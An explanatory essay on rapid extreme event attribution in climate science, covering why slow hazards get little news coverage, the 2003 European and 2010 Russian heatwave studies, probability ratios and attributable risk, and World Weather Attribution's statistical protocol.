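# Rapid Extreme Event Attribution and Public Concern about Slow Hazards

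## Why slow hazards make poor news, and what event attribution adds

Extreme event attribution is the branch of climate science that estimates how much a particular cause, usually human greenhouse gas emissions, changed the probability or intensity of a heatwave, flood, drought or storm. Researchers compare the world as it is with a counterfactual world without those emissions. The field dates from the early 2000s. In rapid attribution, which began about a decade later, researchers publish their estimate within days or weeks, while the disaster is still in the news. They hope an estimate published then will draw attention to a danger that is otherwise hard to see.

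Climate change is hard to see because it is a diffuse hazard, meaning that its harm is spread over time, places and causes. Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular time. Climate is the long-run pattern of weather in a place, usually measured over thirty years, and it includes how often extremes occur as well as the averages. Suppose warming turns a hot summer that used to come once a century into one that comes every thirty years. Someone who lives through one such summer feels the same heat in either climate, and can't tell from it that the odds have changed.

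Although climate change is gradual, it harms people through the weather. Otto, Clarke and colleagues note in *10 years of rapidly disentangling drivers of extreme weather disasters* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, already expected in 1990 that changes in extremes would affect society more than changes in averages. So people who notice climate change at all mostly experience it as disasters that might have happened without it.

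### What gets into the news

*The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) gives the classic explanation of why editors pass over slow developments. It lists twelve factors that affect whether an event becomes news. The first is frequency, meaning the time an event needs to unfold and acquire meaning. The closer that time is to the interval between two issues of a newspaper, the more likely the paper is to report the event. A daily paper can report a murder in its next edition, but a dam takes so long to build that the paper reports only its opening.

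Several of Galtung and Ruge's other factors also count against slow hazards. An event must reach a certain size before anyone records it, and it is more likely to become news if it has one clear meaning and if a reporter can present it as the act of named people. Warming has many causes, and its effects differ from place to place. Galtung and Ruge also held that journalists prefer negative news, partly because bad events can happen quickly, as when a house burns down in far less time than it took to build. Bad news that develops slowly therefore loses much of this advantage.

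Galtung and Ruge called their factors common-sense psychology and had not watched any journalists at work. They also allowed that weeklies and yearbooks make up for some of what the dailies miss. Two British journalism scholars, Harcup and O'Neill, later checked such lists against printed newspapers twice, and they describe both attempts in *What is news?* (2016). For a list published in 2001, they examined the main page stories in three national dailies over a month in 1999 and identified ten requirements, including surprise, bad news, magnitude, relevance to the audience and "follow-up" (a subject already in the news). For the 2016 list, they examined ten titles over a week in November 2014 and identified fifteen, with separate headings for conflict, drama, striking pictures or video, and the likelihood that readers would share the story on social media.

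On most days, climate change in general meets few news values besides magnitude and bad news. A flood can meet half the list in an afternoon. Because follow-up is also a news value, a finding about the flood's cause has an advantage in the week of the flood that it would lack six months later. Harcup and O'Neill warn against relying too heavily on any such list. Published stories reflect how journalists treated a subject as much as why they chose it, and luck and convenience also affect what runs.

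Data on news coverage fit the theory fairly well. Fetzer and Garg (2025) measured how media reacted to disasters in other countries, using 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Coverage rose after disasters, but disproportionately for earthquakes, accidents and wildfires. Floods, droughts and extreme temperatures got less, though they are the disasters most closely tied to climate. Wildfires fit the theory less well, since warming can worsen them too, but they may get more coverage because they are spectacular to film.

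Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy?* (2017) cites their finding that for every person a volcano kills, nearly 40,000 people have to die in a food shortage for the same chance of coverage on US television news. Eisensee and Strömberg also found that American relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, which has nothing to do with how much help the victims need. They concluded that competing stories reduce coverage of disasters, and that less coverage leads to less relief.

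### Focusing events and distance

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined it in a 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda. He argued that statistics about a problem are often not enough, and that it also needs a push from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland made the idea easier to measure in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his definition of a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or points to future harm, in a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

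Birkland's word "potential" matters because nobody can tell beforehand which disasters will have the effect, and many have none. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract just as much attention but seldom change the law. Slow problems usually prompt action in another way, as indicators such as case counts accumulate. DeLeo and his co-authors, Birkland among them, found that COVID-19 fit the definition poorly, since the pandemic was neither sudden nor confined to one area and experts had expected something like it. It still dominated the congressional and media agendas. A hazard can evidently gain attention without a focusing event if its indicators rise fast enough, but global temperature rises much more slowly than case counts in an epidemic.

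A heatwave can meet Birkland's definition even though climate change cannot. But if people don't connect the heatwave to climate change, it may focus attention only on hospitals and power cuts. Event attribution quantifies the connection by estimating how much climate change altered the heatwave's likelihood or intensity.

Psychologists study this problem in terms of psychological distance, the feeling that a risk is remote. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, distinguish four kinds: distance in time, distance in place, social distance (it will happen to people unlike me) and uncertainty about whether it will happen. They surveyed 1,822 people across Great Britain in early 2010. Respondents who felt climate change to be closer were generally more concerned about it. This is a correlation from one survey, and people who already worry may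 notice nearby effects more readily. Unexpectedly, respondents who thought climate change would hit developing countries hardest, a form of distance, were more prepared to act.

Supporters of attribution have leaned on this idea. The climatologist Heidi Cullen wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the new science "brings climate change to our doorsteps" (quoted in *Science and journalism revisit the attribution of extreme weather to climate change*, Physics Today, 2016). But the premise may be out of date. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the literature and found that most people in opinion polls already see climate change as happening now and close by, and that reducing the distance does not reliably lead people to act. Action is a different outcome from concern, so a local, dated, quantified event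 might still make people more worried, but the review gives reason not to assume that it will.

### The old formula

For years, scientists and reporters who were asked whether climate change was behind a disaster usually answered that no single event can be attributed to climate change. In January 2003, while the Thames stood about 30 centimetres from his kitchen door, the Oxford climate physicist Myles Allen heard a representative of the UK's Met Office say on the radio that warming might make such floods more frequent, but that it was impossible to attribute this one to past emissions. *Q&A* (Tandon, 2024), a history of the field for the website Carbon Brief, quotes the commentary Allen wrote that month for *Nature*, in which he asked whether attribution was impossible in principle or only for the time being.

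The formula stayed in use after the science behind it was out of date. Otto and her co-authors complain that influential media outlets kept repeating it after researchers published the first attribution study in 2004. Politicians also found it useful. Eco-Business' *Unnatural disasters* reports that Tony Abbott, then Australia's prime minister, and his environment minister, Greg Hunt, both said it after the 2013 bushfires in New South Wales.

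Part of it is still right. Many conditions have to line up to produce a flood or a heatwave, and chance almost always plays some part. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) accepted that scientists usually cannot give a definite yes or no when asked whether climate change "caused" an event. Allen compared the problem to smoking. A smoker with lung cancer might have developed it without cigarettes, so nobody can be sure that smoking caused that particular case, but epidemiologists can calculate how much smoking raises the risk. In a *New Scientist* report that Resilience reposted, he added that epidemiologists can compare large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, whereas climate scientists have only one Earth and must simulate others for comparison.

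Scientists can say something about warming's role in an event even when they cannot say that warming caused it. The National Academies committee judged that "we cannot say that warming caused this" no longer held as an unqualified blanket statement. It replaced that statement with two answerable questions: whether climate change has made events of that severity more or less likely, and by how much it strengthened or weakened the particular event. The committee had most confidence in the answers for extreme heat and cold, and little or none for severe thunderstorms.

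The answers to these new questions can also be unwelcome. World Weather Attribution (WWA), the best-known group doing rapid studies, examined the drought behind a food crisis in Madagascar and found that climate change had played at most a small part. Poverty, poor infrastructure and dependence on rain-fed farming mattered more. Otto and her co-authors, who include WWA's leading figures, warn that some commentators have blamed disasters on climate change alone and left out the conditions that made people vulnerable.

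Philip Mote, a member of the National Academies committee, went further than the committee did. He told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the old formula was "a copout" and that every extreme event bears the fingerprint of climate change, which is more than most single studies could establish. Judith Curry, a climatologist then at Georgia Tech, found nothing in the committee's work to convince her that event attribution was feasible. The policy scholar Roger Pielke still argues in *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?* that it is not, starting from the definition of weather as the atmosphere at one particular time. His objection has some force against anyone who claims to have found the cause of one storm. But most researchers in the field, as the committee noted, estimate the odds for a class of events like the one observed, and the objection has less force against that work.

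### From 2003 to 2026

Researchers first answered Allen's question in less than two years, but took another ten to start producing answers while events were still in the news.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2003 | *Nature* publishes Allen's commentary |
| Summer 2003 | A heatwave kills tens of thousands of people in Europe |
| December 2004 | Peter Stott, Allen and a colleague conclude that human influence very probably at least doubled the risk of such a summer |
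| December 2014 | WWA, founded that year, publishes its first study |
| 2015 | WWA publishes six rapid studies |
| March 2016 | The National Academies committee retires the blanket formula |
| 2023 | WWA publishes 15 rapid studies |
| January 2026 | WWA's total stands at more than 100 |

The death toll of the 2003 heatwave shows how hard it is to count diffuse harm. Tandon gives about 20,000 deaths, while *Science*, as quoted in Physics Today, put the toll above 70,000. Heat deaths seldom happen in one place where a reporter could count them, and statisticians mostly estimate them afterwards as the excess over the expected number of deaths.

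The founders of World Weather Attribution (WWA) wanted to reach people while they were still discussing a disaster. In its guide for journalists, *Reporting extreme weather and climate change*, the group observes that the main question after a disaster is increasingly whether climate change caused it. A journal paper may not answer that until a year or more later. In *A protocol for vulnerability and exposure assessment in rapid extreme event attribution*, Singh, Arrighi and colleagues describe the group's aim as informing discussion while the disaster is fresh in people's minds and governments are deciding how to rebuild.

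Event attribution can raise public concern only if researchers calculate a sound number and publish it before attention moves on, and journalists report it without changing its meaning. Readers then have to believe it, and that belief has to make them more concerned about the hazard than the disaster alone would have. Climate scientists can vouch for the calculation, but the later steps depend on journalists and readers, so even a sound number may not raise concern. For artificial intelligence, the similar questions are whether researchers can attribute an incident to what an AI system made possible, and whether the public becomes more concerned when they do.

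## The 2003 heatwave study and the calculation behind it

Allen's commentary on the Thames flood, *Liability for climate change* (2003), asked whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. A claim would fail if every expert witness repeated that no single event can be attributed to climate change. Instead of seeking a yes-or-no answer, Allen proposed that emitters pay for a share of the damage equal to the share of the risk they had added, averaged over all the estimates that fit the evidence. He called this a "mean likelihood-weighted liability", as quoted in the New Statesman. Floods in Germany in 2002, for example, cost about €9 billion. If emissions had quadrupled the risk of those floods, which nobody had shown, three quarters of the risk would be due to emissions, and emitters would owe €6.75 billion.

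The scheme needed an estimate for a real disaster, and a few months later Europe had a deadly heatwave in the summer of 2003. Peter Stott, of the Met Office's Hadley Centre, studied it with Allen and Dáithí Stone at Oxford. *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) estimated how much human influence had raised the risk of such a summer. *Nature* also ran a commentary by Allen and Lord, *Who will pay for the damaging consequences of climate change?*, so liability was still under discussion.

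### How the study worked

Stott and his co-authors first had to decide what counted as the event. They used the average temperature of the whole summer over a large region covering much of continental Europe and the Mediterranean, whereas people in Paris experienced the heatwave as a run of dangerous days and nights in August. They set a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average, which only the summer of 2003 had exceeded since the instrumental record began in 1851.

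Lloyd and Shepherd point out in *Environmental catastrophes, climate change, and attribution* (2020) that this step replaced a single event with a class of events. The question changed from why this heatwave happened to how often a European summer passes the 1.6°C threshold, which climate scientists can study with the same statistics they use for any other change in climate. Averaging over a season and a continent also made a warming trend easier to detect, because such averages vary less from year to year than the temperature of one city in one week.

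Stott and his co-authors next checked whether people had warmed the region. Researchers do this with a method called detection and attribution, which the climate scientist Andrew Dessler explains in a textbook chapter he posted in 2026. They run a climate model with one influence at a time, such as greenhouse gases or air pollution, and record the temperature pattern each produces. They then use regression to find how much of each pattern is present in the observations. Stott's team found that human influence had likely warmed the region's summers, and that natural influences alone did not fit the observed change.

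They then used the Hadley Centre's climate model, HadCM3, to estimate the chance that a summer in the climate of the 1990s would pass the threshold. They estimated this chance both with human influence and in a counterfactual climate that responded only to natural influences such as volcanoes and the sun. Both estimates were uncertain, so they obtained a range of possible ratios between the two.

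They concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk. The IPCC's *Attributable Changes in the Risk of Extremes* (2007), a section of its fourth assessment, gives the best estimate as a fourfold increase. The Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives the range as a factor of 2 to 10. A reporter could have described the same calculation as "at least doubled", "about quadrupled" or "up to ten times".

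The IPCC also noted that Stott and his co-authors had assumed that warming raised average summer temperatures without changing how much they varied from year to year, which could have affected the result. Other researchers had found weak evidence that European summers were becoming more variable, possibly because dry soils amplify heat, and more variable summers would produce more extremes even with the same average. The IPCC added that studying shorter and more local heatwaves would need finer models. The study therefore supports a claim about hot summers across a continent much more strongly than one about the days in August when most people would have noticed the heat.

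Stott and his co-authors call it an "ill-posed question" whether human influence caused the heatwave in a simple deterministic sense, because almost any such event might have happened by chance in an unaltered climate. News coverage soon dropped the distinction between causing a heatwave and raising its odds. *Human Activity to Blame For 2003 Heatwave* (2004), an online news item from the month of publication, reports the doubled risk in its first sentence, but its headline mentions only the blame.

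### The probability ratio and the fraction of attributable risk

Two simple formulas express the result. Let P1 be the probability of the event in the world as it is, and P0 its probability in the counterfactual world. Then:

PR = P1 / P0

FAR = 1 − P0 / P1 = 1 − 1/PR

The probability ratio (PR) is how many times as likely the event has become. The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is the share of today's risk that would disappear without the cause. A PR of 1 means no change and gives a FAR of 0. A PR of 2 gives a FAR of 0.5, so the 2004 finding that human influence had at least doubled the risk means that human influence accounts for at least half of today's risk. If the cause makes an event rarer, as warming does with cold days, PR is below 1 and FAR is negative.

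Dessler uses the example of a hypothetical city with a climate like that of Houston, Texas. Without climate change, the temperature reaches about 38°C on 1.5% of days. In today's climate, it reaches that level on 6% of days. PR is therefore 6 / 1.5 = 4, and FAR is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. In a thousand days, the city has 60 of these hot days instead of 15, and the 45 extra days are three quarters of the total.

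A FAR of 0.75 means that climate change made the event four times as likely, not that it supplied three quarters of the heat. Dessler finds the effect on intensity by holding the probability fixed and comparing temperatures. A day as rare as today's 38°C day would have reached 36°C in the counterfactual climate, so climate change added 2°C. "Four times as likely" and "2°C hotter" describe the same shift between the two curves, though the first sounds much more alarming. Dessler thinks the temperature difference is usually more useful for working out impacts.

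The ratio also depends on how extreme the event is. In Dessler's example a 42°C day has gone from 0.013% of days to 0.19%, which gives a PR of about 15, although the climate has warmed by the same 2°C. On a bell curve, the probability falls faster and faster with distance from the average. Moving the whole curve sideways therefore multiplies the small probabilities far from the middle by much more than the larger ones close to it. For two bell curves of the same width σ, separated by a distance d, the ratio of their heights at temperature x is

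PR = exp[d(x − m)/σ²]

where m is the point halfway between the two averages. If x is twice as far from m, the ratio is squared. Dessler's two curves peak at about 33°C and 35°C, so m is 34°C. A 38°C day lies four degrees above that and a 42°C day lies eight degrees above it. Squaring the PR of 4 gives 16, close to the 15 that Dessler reads from the curves.

For heat, the ratio depends a good deal on the threshold. An error in the model's average temperature also matters, because it moves the threshold to a different part of the curve. River flows and heavy rain often follow a Pareto distribution, whose tail thins out more slowly, so their ratio can stay roughly constant however high the threshold.

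When P0 is close to zero, a tiny change in it produces a large change in the ratio P1/P0. Suppose an event has a 1% chance today. If its chance without warming was 0.01%, PR is 100, and if it was 0.001%, PR is 1,000. A thousand simulated years of the counterfactual climate would probably contain no such event in either case, so researchers could not tell the two cases apart by counting events. Instead, they have to fit a curve to the less extreme years and extend it beyond the data.

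Ciavarella, Cotterill and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Prolonged Siberian heat of 2020 almost impossible without human influence*, which studied the average temperature of Siberia from January to June 2020. One dataset gave a PR of more than 3,600 since 1900. Another gave more than 23,000, but it began only in 1979, and the researchers describe the result as a huge extrapolation from 40 years of data. Their combined best estimate, using observations and models, was about 90,000, with a lower bound near 500. Because the estimates are so unstable, they prefer to say that the true ratio is probably greater than the lower bound, and they describe such heat as virtually impossible without human influence. A headline quoting 90,000 would look far more dramatic than one quoting 500, but the data give little support for the larger number. FAR hardly changes between the two, rising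 from 0.998 for a ratio of 500 to 0.99999 for a ratio of 90,000.

Dessler observes that Houston had no day above 40°C in the 1970s but had some between 2016 and 2025, and concludes that such days would count as "virtually impossible" without climate change. But ten years without such a day can't show that its probability is zero. Even if each day's weather were independent of the last, a daily probability of several hundredths of a percent would be compatible with no occurrences in about 3,650 days. Dessler also notes that climate change explains much of the shift between the two periods but not necessarily all of it.

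### Necessary but not sufficient

FAR compares how often events happen in two climates, so a FAR of 0.75 does not by itself mean there is a 75% chance that this particular heatwave would not have happened without human influence. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) shows when that reading is correct. It uses a theory of causation that co-author Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, had developed from the old idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened.

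The theory separates two things that people mean by "cause". A necessary cause is one without which the event would not have happened, although it may have needed other conditions too. A sufficient cause always brings the event about, although the event may also happen without it. Each has a probability:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both the cause and the event did occur.
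- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the event, given that neither occurred.

Hannart and his co-authors illustrate the difference between PN and PS with a gunshot. Someone fires a gun in what looks like an empty place, and the bullet hits a person a kilometre away. The victim would be unhurt if nobody had fired, so PN is close to 1. But a bullet fired from there would hardly ever hit anyone, and a light gust could have turned this one aside. PS is therefore close to 0, though a court would still hold the shooter responsible.

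FAR equals PN under two conditions. The first, exogeneity, requires that nothing else distorts the comparison by influencing both the cause and the event. Climate modellers meet this condition by setting greenhouse gas levels from outside the simulated climate. The second, monotonicity, requires that the cause never prevents an event that would have happened without it. For heat, this means that any weather conditions that would produce the heatwave in the cooler climate would also produce it in the warmer one.

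The 38°C example shows why. If warming never prevents a hot day, all days fall into three groups: 1.5% would reach 38°C in either climate, 4.5% reach it only because of warming, and 94% stay below it in both. Hot days therefore make up 6% of days in today's climate, and the chance that one picked at random depended on warming is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, which is the FAR. PS is the chance that warming would make a day hot if it would not have been hot in the counterfactual climate. Such days make up 98.5% of the total, so PS is 4.5 / 98.5, or less than 5%.

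If warming sometimes prevents a hot day, FAR is only a lower bound for PN. Some of the original 1.5% would have disappeared, and warming would have to account for more of the hot days that remain. In the extreme case all of them would be new, and PN would be 1. Hannart and his co-authors consider this kind of prevention physically unrealistic for a broad class of events. That seems reasonable for summer heat but less obviously true of a storm, which might have followed a different track in the other climate.

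They then reanalysed the 2003 heatwave. In the simulations, a summer like 2003 came once in 100 to 1,000 years with human influence and once in 350 to 2,500 years without it. They chose 125 and 1,250 years respectively from these ranges, which gives a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.0072. They described emissions as "very likely" a necessary cause and almost certainly not a sufficient one. This PN is higher than the original study's 0.75, but it is more an illustration than a new estimate, because the ranges overlap and other choices within them would give very different answers.

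A very low PS is normal for a rare event, because even in the warmer climate a summer like 2003 needs unusual weather that does not occur in most years. For ordinary events the pattern is reversed. Hannart and his co-authors point out that emissions were almost certainly sufficient, but not necessary, for the summer of 2003 *not* to be unusually cold.

The answer also changes when Hannart and his co-authors ask whether at least one such summer would occur in 200 years, rather than in 2003 alone. With their illustrative figures, the chance was about one in seven without emissions and four in five with them. PN and PS both came to about 0.8, so emissions were likely to be both necessary and sufficient. This calculation treats the climate as equally warm throughout the 200 years, which they admit is unrealistic. Allowing for gradual warming would reduce both figures, and could reduce PS a lot.

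A civil court asks whether the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant, which requires a PN above one half. That corresponds to a PR above 2, so the 2004 finding that the risk had "at least doubled" is useful to a claimant, though the claimant would still have to connect a continental average to a particular injury. A government deciding whether to cut emissions needs PN to judge how much a cut would reduce the danger, and PS to judge what will happen if it does nothing.

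The distinction also answers a common objection, which Hannart and his co-authors take from the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, that every event has many causes and so can't be attributed to any one of them. This assumes that a real cause must be both necessary and sufficient, a standard that few causes would meet and the gunshot would not. Hannart's team argues that climate scientists had been too timid in saying that emissions changed only the odds. When PN is high, they think scientists can say that emissions are likely to have caused the event, provided they specify that they mean a necessary cause, though readers may not take in that proviso.

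Epidemiologists had used the same fraction for decades, usually calling it the "attributable fraction", and some had already warned about misreading it. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes a hypothetical group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The attributable fraction is 6/24, or 0.25. The radiation may have caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, and so contributed to all 24, even though only six of these soldiers would otherwise have been free of leukaemia after 20 years. The fraction is 0.25 in both cases, and only knowledge of the biology could show which explanation is right.

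So the attributable fraction can be far lower than the chance that an exposure contributed to someone's illness. PN has the same problem, because it also counts only cases that would not have occurred within the period without the exposure. Similarly, a heatwave that would have passed the threshold anyway, but that warming made a degree hotter, adds nothing to FAR, even though the extra degree may have killed people. Researchers have to examine intensity as well as probability to detect that contribution.

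### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In July 2010 the average temperature in western Russia was more than 5°C above normal, and smoke from wildfires covered Moscow. The University of Oxford's *Russian heat wave 'had both manmade and natural causes'* reports about 55,000 deaths and the loss of a quarter of the year's crops. The following year two groups of climate scientists published seemingly opposite explanations of the heatwave.

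Dole, Hoerling and colleagues, in *Was There a Basis for Anticipating the 2010 Russian Heat Wave?*, wanted to know whether forecasters could have given early warning. They found no warming trend in the region's July temperatures between 1880 and 2009. The immediate cause was a blocking high, an area of high pressure that stays in place for weeks and brings sinking air and clear skies. They ran two atmospheric models 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010, and compared the results with runs under average conditions from earlier decades. Some individual runs produced similar blocking by chance, but on average the conditions of 2010 did little to bring it about. Dole and his co-authors concluded that the heatwave was mainly natural and that warming was very unlikely to have contributed substantially to its magnitude. (A storyline study would have taken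 the blocking high as given and asked how much hotter warming had made the air beneath it.)

Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, counted records instead. In a stable climate, the chance that the latest year is the hottest of *n* years is 1/*n*, so new records become rarer as the series gets longer. A warming trend produces more records, and the increase depends on the size of the trend relative to the ordinary variation between years, as Rahmstorf explained in a blog post, *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011). For July in Moscow, the local trend had multiplied the expected number of records in the past decade by five, which corresponds to a FAR of 0.8. Rahmstorf and Coumou wrote that there was roughly an 80% probability that the 2010 record would not have occurred without warming, and that their results contradicted those of Dole's group.

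In March, The Moscow Times reported one study under the headline *Last Summer's Heat Wave Was 'Natural'* (2011). In October, Mongabay reported the other under *Killer Russian heatwave product of climate change* (2011). Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, had told his Security Council during the disaster, before either study appeared, that the heat was evidence of global climate change.

Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, argued that the two groups had answered different questions. Otto and her co-authors used an atmospheric model run on volunteers' home computers. They had 1,600 simulations for the 1960s and 1,200 for the 2000s, enough to estimate how often very rare heat occurs. Heat like that of July 2010 came once in 99 years in the 1960s simulations and once in 33 years in the 2000s simulations.

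The same two curves also show that a once-in-33-years heatwave was about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. That is a small part of an anomaly of more than 5°C, so the size of the heatwave was mostly natural, as Dole's group had concluded. But the extra degree tripled the chance of passing the 2010 threshold, which gives a FAR of about 0.67, so most of the risk was due to the warming trend, as Rahmstorf and Coumou had argued.

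Otto and her co-authors objected to Rahmstorf and Coumou's wording that there was an 80% chance the record would not have occurred without warming. They thought it clearer to say that warming had multiplied the probability by five, or that 80% of the current risk was due to the trend. Three years later, Otto co-wrote the paper with Hannart and Pearl that set out the conditions under which Rahmstorf and Coumou's wording is correct. Their sentence was therefore easier to defend than it had seemed in 2012, at least if warming never prevents such heat.

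The two sides were not fully reconciled, because they also disagreed about whether the region had warmed. Only if it had warmed could the probability have risen as Otto's group described. Dole's group fitted a straight line to temperatures from 1880 onwards and found no warming trend. Otto's group started in 1950, partly because station records were more reliable after that, and compared the region's temperature with the global temperature. They found that the region had warmed at nearly twice the global rate, with a wide margin of error. Dole's group also acknowledged that 50 simulations were too few to judge changes in the most extreme heat, and their projections suggested that the risk might be about to rise quickly.

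Otto and her co-authors described their figures as illustrative. Their model ran 3°C too hot before they corrected it, and the ratio for a heatwave depends on the exact threshold. They also compared two decades without separating human influence from other causes of the warming between them. Their threefold increase is therefore weaker evidence about human influence than the 2003 study's finding, but it shows how one modest shift in temperature can support both headlines.

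## How a rapid study is produced within days

Rapid studies take days or weeks, whereas Stott and his co-authors published their estimate sixteen months after the 2003 heatwave. Nine named storms hit Spain, Portugal and Morocco between 16 January and 17 February 2026, and WWA released its study of them on 26 February, according to AFP's *Climate change fuelled deadly rainstorms in Iberia, Morocco* (2026).

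WWA can work this quickly because it settled most of its method long before the storms formed. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) set out eight steps that the group had developed over about two dozen studies. *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution* (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller method for merging observations with climate models. Another later paper, by Singh and colleagues, described how the group now reviews exposure (who and what stood in the way of the weather) and vulnerability (how easily they came to harm).

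### Choosing and defining the event

Partners of World Weather Attribution (WWA) at the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre monitor disaster alerts and issue a "trigger" when an event has major humanitarian consequences, the WWA researcher Clair Barnes told Mongabay (2025). A core team meets once a week to decide which events it can study. WWA lists its criteria as the number of people affected, the amount of damage and whether a government has declared an emergency. Philip and her co-authors also recommend looking at losses as a share of the population or economy, because selecting by absolute losses favours events in large and rich countries.

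When the WWA team chooses events to study, it does not consider whether climate change is likely to have played a part, according to its guide on PreventionWeb. If it chose events hoping to find an influence, its studies as a whole would exaggerate the effect of warming. Even a neutral rule leaves some bias, because events that warming has made rarer, such as cold spells, come up for study less often. The share of WWA studies that find an influence is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all extreme weather that warming has affected.

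A study must also be feasible. The team needs a long enough record of past weather, models that can simulate this kind of event, local experts and enough staff. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh et al., 2021) explains that the group does rapid studies only on types of event it has experience with, which it gains through slower studies.

Next, the researchers define the event. They choose one variable to measure severity, then an area, a duration and a season, and they count everything at least as severe as the observed event. Philip and her co-authors prefer a definition that matches the harm or captures how unusual the weather was over one that shows climate change most clearly. If heat in India mainly harms people who work outdoors, the afternoon temperature is a sensible choice. In Europe, where many victims are elderly and indoors, a three-day average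 may be better. Researchers sometimes have to compromise because a thunderstorm can cause a flash flood within an hour, but they often have only daily rainfall data.

### Fitting a curve to past extremes

The simplest way to see whether an extreme has become more common is to count how often it occurred in an earlier and a later period. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* gives the example of Heathrow airport, where the year's highest temperature passed 35°C once between 1960 and 1991 and six times between 1992 and 2024. That suggests roughly a sixfold increase, but one more hot year in the earlier period would have halved the ratio, and one fewer would have made it infinite.

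Researchers get a steadier answer by using the less extreme years too. They take the highest value from each year, such as the hottest or wettest day, and fit a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a family of curves designed for the maxima of large samples. The probability that a year's maximum stays below a value x is

F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ fixes where the yearly maxima cluster, and the scale σ fixes how widely they spread. The shape ξ controls how quickly the upper tail thins out. For heat ξ is usually negative, which gives the curve an upper limit. For heavy rain it is usually near zero or positive, and the curve has no limit. (For droughts the team often fits a Pareto distribution to the driest 10 or 20% of years instead.)

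To include climate change, the researchers let the curve move with the global mean temperature T, which they smooth over four years to remove most of the effect of El Niño. They assume that warming shifts the curve for heat without changing its width:

μ = μ0 + αT, with σ constant

For rainfall they assume that warming stretches the whole curve by the same percentage:

μ = μ0 exp(αT/μ0) and σ = σ0 exp(αT/μ0)

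In both cases the data determine α, the strength of the trend. The exponential form for rain comes from the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, under which air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree of warming.

The researchers then evaluate the fitted curve at today's global temperature and at that of the counterfactual climate. This gives P1 and P0, and hence the probability ratio (PR). The return period, the average time between such events, is 1 divided by the yearly probability. The two resulting curves also give the change in intensity.

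At an imaginary weather station, rainfall on the wettest day of the year follows a GEV curve with μ = 50 mm, σ = 15 mm and ξ = 0. The probability of a day with at least 105 mm of rain is about 2.5% a year, so its return period is 40 years. Suppose the fit shows that warming has made extreme rain 10% heavier. Dividing μ and σ by 1.1 gives their values in the counterfactual climate, about 45.5 and 13.6 mm, where the return period for 105 mm was 79 years. The PR is therefore about 2. Rainfall on a once-in-40-years day has risen from about 95 mm to 105 mm.

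For heat, the fitted curve's upper limit can make the probability ratio (PR) meaningless. In 2018 the highest daily average temperature at De Bilt in the Netherlands broke the previous record by 1.6°C. The curve gave a day that hot a return period of very roughly 300 years in the current climate, but the temperature was far above the curve's upper limit for 1900. The probability in 1900 (P0) was therefore formally zero, and the PR was infinite. Philip and her co-authors preferred to say that the event was extremely unlikely around 1900, because the infinite value depends on several assumptions about the curve.

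The researchers estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw years at random from the record, with repeats allowed, until they have a new record of the same length, and fit the curve again. After about 1,000 repetitions, they take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the range for the probability ratio (PR) excludes 1, the change is statistically significant.

The team must decide whether to include the new disaster in the fit, which Philip and her co-authors call a "thorny question". The disaster is real data, but the team is studying that year only because it was extreme, so including it would exaggerate the trend. Philip and her co-authors have usually left it out and asked whether someone could have detected the change in odds before the event. They still require the fitted curve to give the event a nonzero probability in today's climate.

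### Testing the climate models

A trend that follows global temperature may still have another cause. Irrigation and air pollution both cool hot days in India, for example, and rougher land surfaces can slow the wind. Researchers need climate models to separate these influences.

Many climate models simulate extremes badly, so the team starts with as many as it can and discards those that fail. It first checks whether each model is detailed enough, since a model with a 200 km grid cannot represent a tropical cyclone whose main features are 25 km across. Then it fits the same curve to the model's output and checks whether the curve's width and shape match those from observations within their margins of error. It also checks, less systematically, whether the model produces extremes for the right physical reasons. If fewer than two models pass, Philip and her co-authors do not consider the result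 robust, because the uncertainty range from a single model is usually too narrow.

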